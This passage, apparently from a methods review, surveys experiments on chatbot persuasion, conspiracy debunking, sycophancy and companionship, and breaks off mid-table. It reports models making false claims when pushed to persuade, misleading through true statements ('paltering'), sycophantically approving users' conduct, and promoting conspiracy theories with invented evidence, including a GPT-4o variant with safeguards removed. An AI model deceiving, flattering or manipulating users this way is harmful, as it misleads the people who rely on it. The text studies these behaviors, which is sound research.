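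The chatbots were mostly accurate, with 81% of claims rated closer to true than false. But the changes that made them more persuasive often made them less accurate. When instructed to rely on facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The team estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce an average shift of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

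The falsehoods were probably a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. In one arm, a model told to make up information made more false claims than the same model given the usual instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pressed for many facts runs out of ones it knows well and makes false claims instead. Larger open models were more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones, so the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is not inevitable.

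Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims drives persuasion, since each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. This is plausible but not certain, because the estimate compares eight styles of instruction that changed much else besides the number of claims, and the interval around the correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

The accuracy ratings are also somewhat uncertain. They correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers, which is good agreement. But the fact-checkers reviewed only 198 messages, all from the older GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate for the other 18 models.

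#### One month later

The team contacted participants in the first study again a month later. In one set of conversations with GPT-4o, the effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 (36% of its original size), and in the other from 9.0 to 3.75 (42%).

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Immediately afterwards, the message had moved them by 6.1 points, clearly less than the conversation had moved the others. At the follow-up a month later, the message's effect was 3.0 points, almost the same as the conversation's 3.2. The intervals around both figures are wide, but the decline in the conversation's advantage was statistically significant. A team that measured only the immediate effect would have concluded that conversation changes minds much more than text does, and would have missed that most or all of this advantage disappeared within a month.

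All of these models were available by May 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the sizes of the effects are probably out of date. Two versions of one model also differed a lot, which strengthens the case for measuring the effects again after each round of training.

### From beliefs towards conduct

A person can change their mind about a carbon target without doing anything differently. Cheng and colleagues studied whether people want to make up after a quarrel, which is closer to behavior. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

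In the first two experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts about a conflict. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI-written reply that either approved of the poster's actions or sided with the critics. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, put things right or change their own behavior. The effects below compare the approving replies with the disapproving ones, on a scale from 1 to 7.

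| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live conversation (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller with real conflicts, and the effect on willingness to repair was less than half as large. People know more about their own conflicts than about one described in a short post, so a chatbot's opinion may influence them less. The live experiment also replaced a fixed reply with an open conversation, which could explain some of the difference. Either way, a team that tested only imagined conflicts would probably have overestimated the effect on real ones.

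Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author changed these results. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, yet it influenced them just as much. Trust ratings may therefore be a poor proxy for influence.

The experiments had no neutral arm, and participants rated themselves only after the exchange, so the gap combines the effects of approval and disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral arm because people often took neutral replies as approval. An arm with no conversation would have avoided that problem. The approving chatbot resembled real products, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, but the chatbot instructed to find the user's behavior morally unacceptable did not.

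It is also harder to tell who was mistaken in the live experiment than in the Reddit posts, which at least came with a verdict from other people. The researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous real conflicts, and only one side told the story. Some participants who became surer that they were right may have been right. Recruitment also narrowed the sample. Of the 1,713 people who signed up, 881 did not qualify, mostly because they had to recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples.

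#### What a letter can show

In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Cheng and colleagues report that 75% of these messages contained an apology or an admission of fault when the AI had disapproved, compared with 50% when it had approved. They describe this analysis as exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the ratings.

A letter is better evidence than a rating in one respect. A rating item such as "I should apologize for what happened" gives the participant the idea of apologizing, and agreeing takes one click. Nothing prompted participants to apologize in the letter, so those who did had to think of it themselves and find the words, which shows that they considered an apology fitting.

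But nobody was going to read the letter. A real apology can be embarrassing, and the other person may reject it or use it against the writer. If half the people who wrote an apology would send one in real life, and nobody else would, the difference between the arms would shrink from 25 percentage points to 12.5. It could shrink further if the people the chatbot had swayed were the least committed. The ratings in the live experiment have a related weakness. The conflicts were in the past, and some participants may already have apologized or lost touch with the other person, in which case their stated willingness to repair the relationship couldn't predict whether they would do so.

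Giving people a choice with consequences gets researchers closer to behavior than a questionnaire about shopping intentions does. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) recorded which product people picked after talking to a shopping assistant, then tested how much they valued it against a $1 cash payment. When the assistant promoted products labeled "Sponsored", 55.5% of people still picked one. People whom an assistant had persuaded valued their choice at least as much as people who had chosen more freely.

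For a quarrel, the equivalent would be to help participants write a message about their own conflict and offer to send it. Researchers could instead ask them two weeks later whether they had been in touch with the other person and what they had said, which would be less intrusive. Their answers would still be self-reports, but about something they had done.

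## Testing whether beliefs move towards the truth and stay there

Suppose a conversation with an assistant lowers someone's belief in a conspiracy theory from 80 to 60 out of 100. How good that result is depends on whether the theory is false, whether the person still answers 60 two months later, and what else they now believe. Researchers have measured all three in debunking experiments, in which an assistant argues against a conspiracy theory the participant believes.

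*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known pair of experiments. American participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The analysis excluded anyone who answered below 50. The debunking group then had a three-round conversation with the same model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The model's prompt included each person's rating and reasons and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the belief. The control group discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

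| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in belief, debunking arm | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in belief, control arm | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Difference between arms (points) | 16.8 | 12.3 |
| Standardized effect (d) | 1.15 | 0.79 |

These figures come from the original version of the paper. A 2026 correction to the data left the overall fall at about 20%.

The percentages are relative to where people started, so a 20% fall takes someone from 80 to 64. In the first experiment, 27.4% of people in the debunking arm ended below 50, compared with 2.4% in the control arm. So nearly three quarters of the people who had the debunking conversation still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false.

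The control arm is especially important in a study that selects people for their high ratings, because some of those ratings are high by chance. If the average rating in a population is 40 and people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, those who first answer 80 will average about 72 the second time, even if nobody argues with them. This is regression to the mean. Belief in the control arms fell by only 1% to 3%, so regression explains little of the result.

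### Measuring durability

Costello, Pennycook and Rand contacted people from the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. Average belief in the debunked theory had barely moved since the end of the conversation, with an estimated change at two months of 0.03 points (95% interval −2.2 to 2.3). In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chatbots' effect shrank by about 60% within a month. This may be because the debunking model answered the evidence each person relied on, whereas the political chatbots argued about a randomly chosen policy.

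By two months, 32.1% of the debunking arm and 31.1% of the control arm had dropped out. In the debunking arm, those who left had started with beliefs similar to those of the people who stayed, but people whose doubts had faded might still have been less willing to return. The researchers allowed for this by assuming that the 14% of participants who missed a follow-up had gone back to their original ratings, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. Attrition at two months was more than double that 14%. If everyone missing by then had gone back to their original rating, an effect of 16.8 points would shrink to about 11.4, which is still large.

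Different calculations can give very different figures for how much of an effect has lasted. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, repeated the procedure in January 2025 with 1,224 US adults who believed an antisemitic theory, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with an unrelated chat. About five weeks later, 896 people returned. Average belief in the debunking arm was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up. That group had kept 12.0 points of its 14.9-point fall, or 80%. But people in the control arm had also become less sure over the five weeks, so some of the 12-point drop would probably have happened without any debunking.

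Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of the immediate change in belief lasted, because each point of a person's immediate change was associated with about half a point of change at the follow-up. Random error in the immediate rating can make this method underestimate how much of an effect lasts. Suppose people's real changes have a standard deviation of 15 points and never fade, but the rating taken just after the conversation also contains random error with a standard deviation of 10. The estimated share would then be 15² / (15² + 10²), or 69%, instead of 100%. Comparing the arms at the follow-up is simpler. Rabb and colleagues also did this, and the effect on belief in the conspiracy theory was still significant.

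### Measuring spillover

A spillover is a change in something that the conversation did not address. In their first experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 15 popular conspiracy theories before and after the conversation, and left out any that matched the one discussed. Average belief in the others fell by 3.05 points in the debunking arm and rose by 1.64 in the control arm. Participants already doubted most of these theories, so their ratings could not fall much.

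For theories that participants initially rated above 50, belief fell by 9.39 points in the debunking arm and 3.32 in the control arm. Nobody argued with the control group, so its fall is probably regression to the mean, and the effect of debunking is the difference of about 6 points. The effect was 5.3 points after two months. Without a control arm, the study would have overstated the immediate spillover by about half.

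Rabb and colleagues tested whether changes in belief carried over to prejudice by asking participants how favorably they viewed Jews. The conversation had no significant effect across all participants, but among the 266 who started with an unfavorable view, it raised favorability by 7.3 points compared with the control arm. The team had planned in advance to test whether the effect depended on initial views, so this is stronger evidence than a subgroup found by searching the data. It is less clear that the change lasted, because the difference between the arms in this small group was not significant five weeks later.

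Effects on behavior are harder to measure. In their second experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that debunking made people more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their conspiracy theory, but had no significant effect on whether they would join a protest in support of it. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each person's theory and asked whether they would sign it. Someone who thought the government was hiding aliens received a petition for more transparency about aliens, which a believer would gladly sign. The researchers discarded the measure because crowd workers judged that only 49% of the petitions they checked opposed the theory at all, a problem that a short pilot would have revealed.

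The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to review 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo had made in sample conversations covering 11 types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. The sample is small compared with the total number of conversations, but these ratings make it unlikely that the model relied heavily on invented evidence.

### The 2026 correction

In 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the journal evaluates it. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had found that their analysis code did not apply the screening rules as the paper described, and that an error in merging code had added spliced rows to the public dataset.

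Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data archive, dated September 29, 2026, has 748 screened participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The primary analyses include the 2,044 people who gave ratings before and after the conversation, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract. The reduction in belief is still about 20%. The researchers told *Science* that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

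A reader could have found part of the problem by adding up the numbers. The accepted manuscript gives 774 participants in the first experiment and 1,553 in the second, which makes 2,327, not 2,190. The numbers by gender for the second experiment add up to only 1,407. Removing the 9.4% of people who said the AI had summarized their belief inaccurately would reduce 1,553 to 1,407, so the team may have counted the total before that exclusion and the genders after it.

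Such mismatches can arise when a team screens participants in one script and counts them in another. It is safer to apply each exclusion once, save the result, and use that file for every analysis and number in the text. The code should also stop if a participant appears twice or a count differs from the expected one. The corrected archive includes a file of expected counts.

Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who wants journals to rerun authors' code before publication. Nyhan also says he and his students reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. Neither check can replace the other, because new experiments test whether the effect is real and rerunning the code tests whether the published numbers follow from the data.

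An effect of 12 to 17 points can still show up when a small share of the rows contain errors. But a lab comparing two versions of an assistant may be looking for a difference of one point, which errors on this scale could create or hide.

### Which part of the conversation matters

*Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) investigated why debunking works in an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of a debunking conversation with an AI. Debunking still worked when the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, asked them to debate it, kept its replies concise, or had it offer facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence. If the eight groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people, too few to reliably detect a difference of less than about 0.3 standard deviations between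 two versions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that facts are necessary than that the other features don't matter.

Whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 955 people in which debunking also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human.

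To test for demand effects, Rabb and colleagues included an arm in which people had the unrelated chat and then read that an AI had classified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this message did, so the message accounts for roughly 4 of the 13.1 points. Rabb and colleagues conclude that demand effects can't explain their results. This test is good but imperfect, because someone who has argued with an assistant for several rounds may feel more pressure to concede than someone who has read a short notice. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that debunking worked better than a plain statement that the belief was wrong, in experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election.

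Debunking may be less effective when a theory is new. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 people in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The effect was smaller (d = 0.38) than in the 2024 paper.

People who seek out a debunking chatbot also differ from paid participants. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined data from a public website that the 2024 team had set up. More of the site's users had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma, and 68% leaned Democratic. After the conversation, 61% of users were less certain of their theory, 23% had not changed and 17% were more certain. The site had no control group, so these shares include ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. The most common pair of ratings was 100 before and 100 after, which could come from firm believers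 or from people playing with the site.

### When doubt spreads to true beliefs

*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to weaken conspiracy beliefs without supplying facts. In a survey of 2,036 Americans, some participants talked to a chatbot that asked for their reasons and then their doubts. Others wrote about either their reasons or their doubts, with no chatbot. Belief fell in all three groups, and the differences between the groups were not significant.

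A fourth group wrote down their doubts about an ordinary belief, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Their belief in it fell about as much as the other groups' belief in conspiracy theories. A method like this could weaken a true belief as easily as a false one, and a researcher who measured only conspiracy beliefs would mistake this for successful debunking.

The size of the effect is uncertain because no group went without a reflection task. Meyer and colleagues gave each person a statement they had rated at least 6 out of 10, so some of the fall in all four groups is probably regression to the mean. That might also explain why reflection without facts seemed to work here, while persuasion without facts failed in *Just the facts*. Or people may question their own beliefs more readily when nobody is trying to change them.

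A study can separate debunking from general doubt by including true claims. If belief in false claims falls by 10 points and belief in true ones by 2, people have become better at telling them apart, but if both fall by 10, they have only become more skeptical. The 2024 experiments allowed a small check of this kind because 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments on mind control. Their belief rose by 6.5 points instead of falling, a significant difference from the other theories. But the estimate comes from about 26 people, and its interval runs from −39 to 52.

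### Arguing in both directions

A stricter test is to have the same model argue both for and against conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran this test in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75, so that it had room to move either way. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. In three experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, while in the other they required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI fact-checker scored the models' claims.

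| Model | Change when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

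When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, arguing for the theory and arguing against it had effects of similar size overall. But in the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

The experiments had no control arm, because earlier control groups had barely changed. Random assignment still gives a sound estimate of the gap between the two directions, which is 25.7 points in the first row. Treating the two effects as equal, however, assumes that people would not have changed on their own. If everyone would have moved down by 2 points anyway, the true effects would be 15.6 points upwards and 10.1 downwards, and promotion would look clearly stronger.

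#### Why belief change needs a separate measure of truth

A developer who measured only how far beliefs moved would give the two versions of GPT-4o nearly the same score, although one made people more accurate and the other less. To tell them apart, the developer has to check whether the theories are true. The fact-checking system classified 91% of them as false and 2% as true, so a fall in belief usually meant a gain in accuracy. Once a developer knows whether each theory is true, they could also apply an accuracy measure such as the Brier score.

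User ratings would have favored the wrong version. In the first two experiments, people rated the version that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative, and thought its arguments were stronger. They saw the two versions as equally unbiased.

Checking the assistant's individual claims isn't enough either. In the second experiment, the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, close to the overall average. Researchers call this use of true statements to mislead "paltering". Because paltering is possible, the 2024 fact-check could not by itself show that the conversations led people to true conclusions.

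False claims also don't explain the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest share of false claims among the three newer models in the table, yet it raised belief the most. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones.

The instruction to be truthful cut GPT-4o's promoting effect by about two thirds, while its debunking effect hardly changed. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, where belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the usual size. Even without the instruction to be truthful, GPT-5.2 was stricter than GPT-4o was with it. When asked to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points on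 average.

#### What people would share, and for how long

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the models argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they believe, since being wrong in public can damage their reputation. The experiment measured only intentions, because participants didn't publish their posts.

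For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard a model argue for a theory then read that the model might have lied, and talked to a second model that corrected the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Few users who are misled in ordinary life would get such a quick and thorough correction. Because the correction came within minutes, the experiments also can't show whether a false belief picked up from an assistant lasts as long as the effects of debunking.

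## Following users over several weeks

The debunking experiments followed people for up to two months, but each person had only one short conversation with the assistant. Many people talk to an assistant every day, so small effects may add up, for instance if each conversation leaves a user slightly more attached. Users can also get used to an assistant (habituation), so an effect that is large on the first day may fade. The conversations may also replace time users would spend with other people (displacement), which a ten-minute experiment can't detect.

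In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations, to make some versions of the chatbot warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. A developer who trained on preferences from first conversations would overestimate how much people like a warm assistant a month later.

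Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended, as a measure of attachment. They were about 6 points sadder with the warm versions, and sadness rose over the month in every arm. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot, so the end of the study may explain it as much as any gradual build-up.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at leaving it rose or fell over time. They found that 23% came to like it less but grew sadder to leave it, which they treat as a sign of dependency. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because 25% of people would land in this group if each trend were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other. Comparing the warm and cold versions of the chatbot gives better evidence. About one more person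 showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from an MIT and OpenAI project that also analyzed real ChatGPT conversations. Participants in the United States talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also randomly assigned participants to choose their own topics, receive a personal prompt each day (such as what they were most grateful for) or receive a non-personal one (such as how historical events shaped technology). The three modes and three topic conditions combined to make nine arms.

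The researchers measured four outcomes every week:

- loneliness, from 1 to 4, with eight questions about feeling isolated
- socialization, from 0 to 5, with six questions about contact with family and friends
- emotional dependence, from 1 to 5, which covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it
- problematic use, from 1 to 5, which covers compulsive use that harms other parts of life

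The table gives the differences at the end of the trial, in points on each scale. The first three rows compare randomly assigned groups, and the last compares people who chose to talk for different amounts of time.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialization | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | not significant | −0.07 | −0.03 |
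| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open topics | +0.03 | not significant | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between arms are small. The largest, 0.11 points on emotional dependence, is about 0.15 of that scale's standard deviation early in the trial, and the effects on loneliness are about 0.05 standard deviations or less. Most participants were far from dependent. After one week, the average rating was 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, close to the bottom of both scales. Fang and colleagues used the week-one ratings as the baseline for these two outcomes, so their analysis leaves out any effect that appeared in the first week.

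#### Time spent with the chatbot

The first three rows are not pure treatment effects either, because the analysis adjusts for how long people used the chatbot, which was itself affected by the version they were assigned. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with the text version and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The adjusted figures estimate how voice and text users would differ if they used the chatbot for the same amount of time. A developer deciding whether to offer the voice needs the total effect, including any effect of the extra time people spend with it.

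The difference could matter. If the standard deviation of daily use were 3 minutes (an invented figure) and the relationship in the last row of the table were causal, the engaging voice's extra 1.8 minutes would raise emotional dependence by 0.06 points. Its advantage over text would then shrink from 0.11 to 0.05.

The association in the last row may not be causal. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and so talk to the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial wouldn't remove this problem, because the breakup came later. The same caution applies to the finding that the advantages of voice disappeared among heavy users, because people chose how heavily to use the voice the researchers assigned them.

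The order of events is a useful check, but it doesn't settle the matter either. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study, reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. But among people who kept using a companion chatbot, more intense use at the first survey did not by itself predict wellbeing at the second (−0.02, 95% interval −0.13 to 0.09).

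The trial is also a weak test of whether chatbot use displaces time with friends, because the average participant used the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over four weeks.

#### Missing people and a missing arm

The final analysis included only 981 (39%) of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded people who missed the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages per session, returned surveys late or used the wrong mode. People who found the chatbot dull or upsetting would be more likely to be excluded. Voice and text may well have differed in how dull people found them, so the arms may no longer have been comparable by the end. Kirk and colleagues let people miss one session a week, and 91% of those who began their trial finished it.

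Loneliness and socialization both fell slightly over the month across all arms of Fang and colleagues' trial. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the season or the holidays, because every participant used a chatbot.

In a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026, *Tailored to you*) analyzed data from 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions in one arm, had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire in another, and had no personal information in the third. People in every arm felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful with each session. By the end, people in two of the arms also reported being less comfortable asking other people for advice. This trial also had no arm without AI, so it can't show that the chatbot caused either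 trend.

The differences between the arms of Akbulut and colleagues' study are more reliable. People in the profile arm ended up 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts for advice than people in the arm without personal information. Neither form of personalization changed how close people felt to the chatbot.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a trial that assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Participants with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal problems. The topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do harm. The assistants kept no memory of earlier sessions.

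The researchers named four primary outcomes in advance, along with a longer list of secondary and exploratory ones. The table compares the sycophantic arm with the neutral arm.

| Outcome | Status | Difference (d) | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference for advice from close people over AI | Primary | 0.19 smaller | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | Primary | 0.08 lower | No |
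| Intellectual humility | Primary | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Primary | 0.06 higher | No |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Exploratory | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with others | Secondary or exploratory | 0.03 lower | No |

Social satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic arm and 5.70 in the neutral arm. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the sycophantic arm was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral arm. People in both arms spent about the same time with others, so the lower satisfaction is not evidence that AI use replaced time with other people. Three weeks may be too short for habits to change, though.

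The comparison also doesn't show that people's satisfaction with their social lives fell. The weekly surveys measured it, but people in the no-assistant arm took only the first and last surveys. The same gap would appear if the neutral assistant made people slightly more satisfied and the sycophantic one had no effect.

The researchers explain the lower satisfaction by a contrast effect. People in the neutral arm felt more understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic arm that gap was 0.13. Statistically, the narrower gap accounts for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the difference, because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants but not how understood people felt. Someone having a bad month with friends might report both a narrower gap and lower satisfaction.

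The effects also showed little sign of accumulating. Users' preference for human advice was already weaker in the sycophantic arm early in the trial and stayed that way. Only their feeling of being understood by the assistant grew with use, and it grew faster in the sycophantic arm than in the neutral one.

In the assistant arms, 84.3% of people completed all 12 sessions, while 90% of the no-assistant arm completed both surveys. The paper reports no significant difference in attrition, but its statistic fits a test of three groups, so the test probably compared only the assistant arms. Comparisons with the no-assistant arm therefore need more caution.

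#### Why certainty did not rise

In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their political views. In the three-week trial, people were more certain of their perspective with the sycophantic assistant than with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than with the neutral one. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly from session to session.

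Part of the explanation may be that the political experiments had no neutral arm. A neutral assistant might have left people almost as certain as the sycophantic one did. People with a personal dilemma often want help deciding, and an assistant can provide it by setting out the options fairly. However, in a single-conversation experiment with 391 people in the same paper, participants rated the sycophantic assistant better than a neutral one at giving them confidence and clarity about what to do (d = 0.39), which counts against this explanation. But they were rating the help the assistant gave, which may differ from how certain people are of their own view.

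A simpler reason for the lack of growth is that participants could change topics between conversations, choosing each time from a list of 16. Someone might discuss a quarrel with a sister on Monday and skipping the gym on Wednesday, and nothing said on Monday would make them more certain about the gym. Political views are more stable, and people can return to the same one many times. The trial therefore can't rule out that weeks of agreement about one belief would make a person steadily more certain of it. Testing that would require people to discuss the same issue repeatedly and rate their certainty before and after each conversation.

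### Companionship, advice and wellbeing

Companion chatbots are designed for friendship or romance, so effects on people's social lives might be easier to find in their users. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to talk to the chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The games took the same amount of time but provided no companionship.

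Compliance was unusually good. Participants did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week, and 155 of them (85%) finished. They sent time-stamped screenshots from the start and end of each session, and one researcher checked them all.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, while 62% of the other group had kept playing the word games.

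These null results rule out only fairly large effects. With about 78 people per arm, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.45. It had only about a 24% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, the size of the difference in social satisfaction in the sycophancy trial.

Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on the finding that people who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their relationships more, and tended to rate the effect more positively. But people who saw the word games as more humanlike also reported larger effects from those, although the correlation was weaker, so some people may just give higher ratings to everything.

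Kirk and colleagues' trial is more informative about wellbeing because it was much larger. After four weeks, the warm and cold chatbots had the same effect on emotional health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so even a difference of 0.1 is unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended slightly worse off than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

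The UK AI Security Institute also tested whether personal advice improves wellbeing. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk with GPT-4o once for 20 minutes, then questioned them again two to three weeks later. This design measures how long an effect lasts, not the effect of repeated use. Participants in eight arms discussed health, careers or relationships, with the model's instructions varying between arms, and those in a control arm discussed hobbies.

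At the follow-up, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. Their wellbeing was slightly lower than the control arm's right after the conversation (by 0.09 on the study's combined scale), but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up (−0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04). People who followed the advice felt better than people who didn't, but this was equally true in the control arm, where the advice was about hobbies. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely to act and to feel better.

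The researchers also counted people whose depression or anxiety scores got clearly worse or rose into the range that suggests a clinical problem. This happened to about 6% to 8% of people in every arm, including the control arm, where people talked about hobbies. Without the control arm, a critic could have blamed the advice for these declines.

### Testing many outcomes

Surveying users repeatedly produces many measurements, which raises the risk of false positives. Guingrich and Graziano compared their two groups on five measures at three points after the trial began, for a total of 15 comparisons. If Replika had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The true chance is lower because the measurements are correlated, but the two significant differences in the desire for company are still weak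 evidence, and they had disappeared by the final survey.

Correcting for multiple tests makes the standard for significance stricter. The MIT and OpenAI trial made two comparisons of voice with text and two of assigned topics with open topics, each on four outcomes, for a total of 16 tests. If there were no real effects, researchers would expect 0.8 false positives on average. The paper's main text reports nine significant results and mentions no correction. The table lists these results in order of p-value, smallest first. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect.

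| Result | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging voice, dependence | under 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| Engaging voice, problematic use | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0063 |
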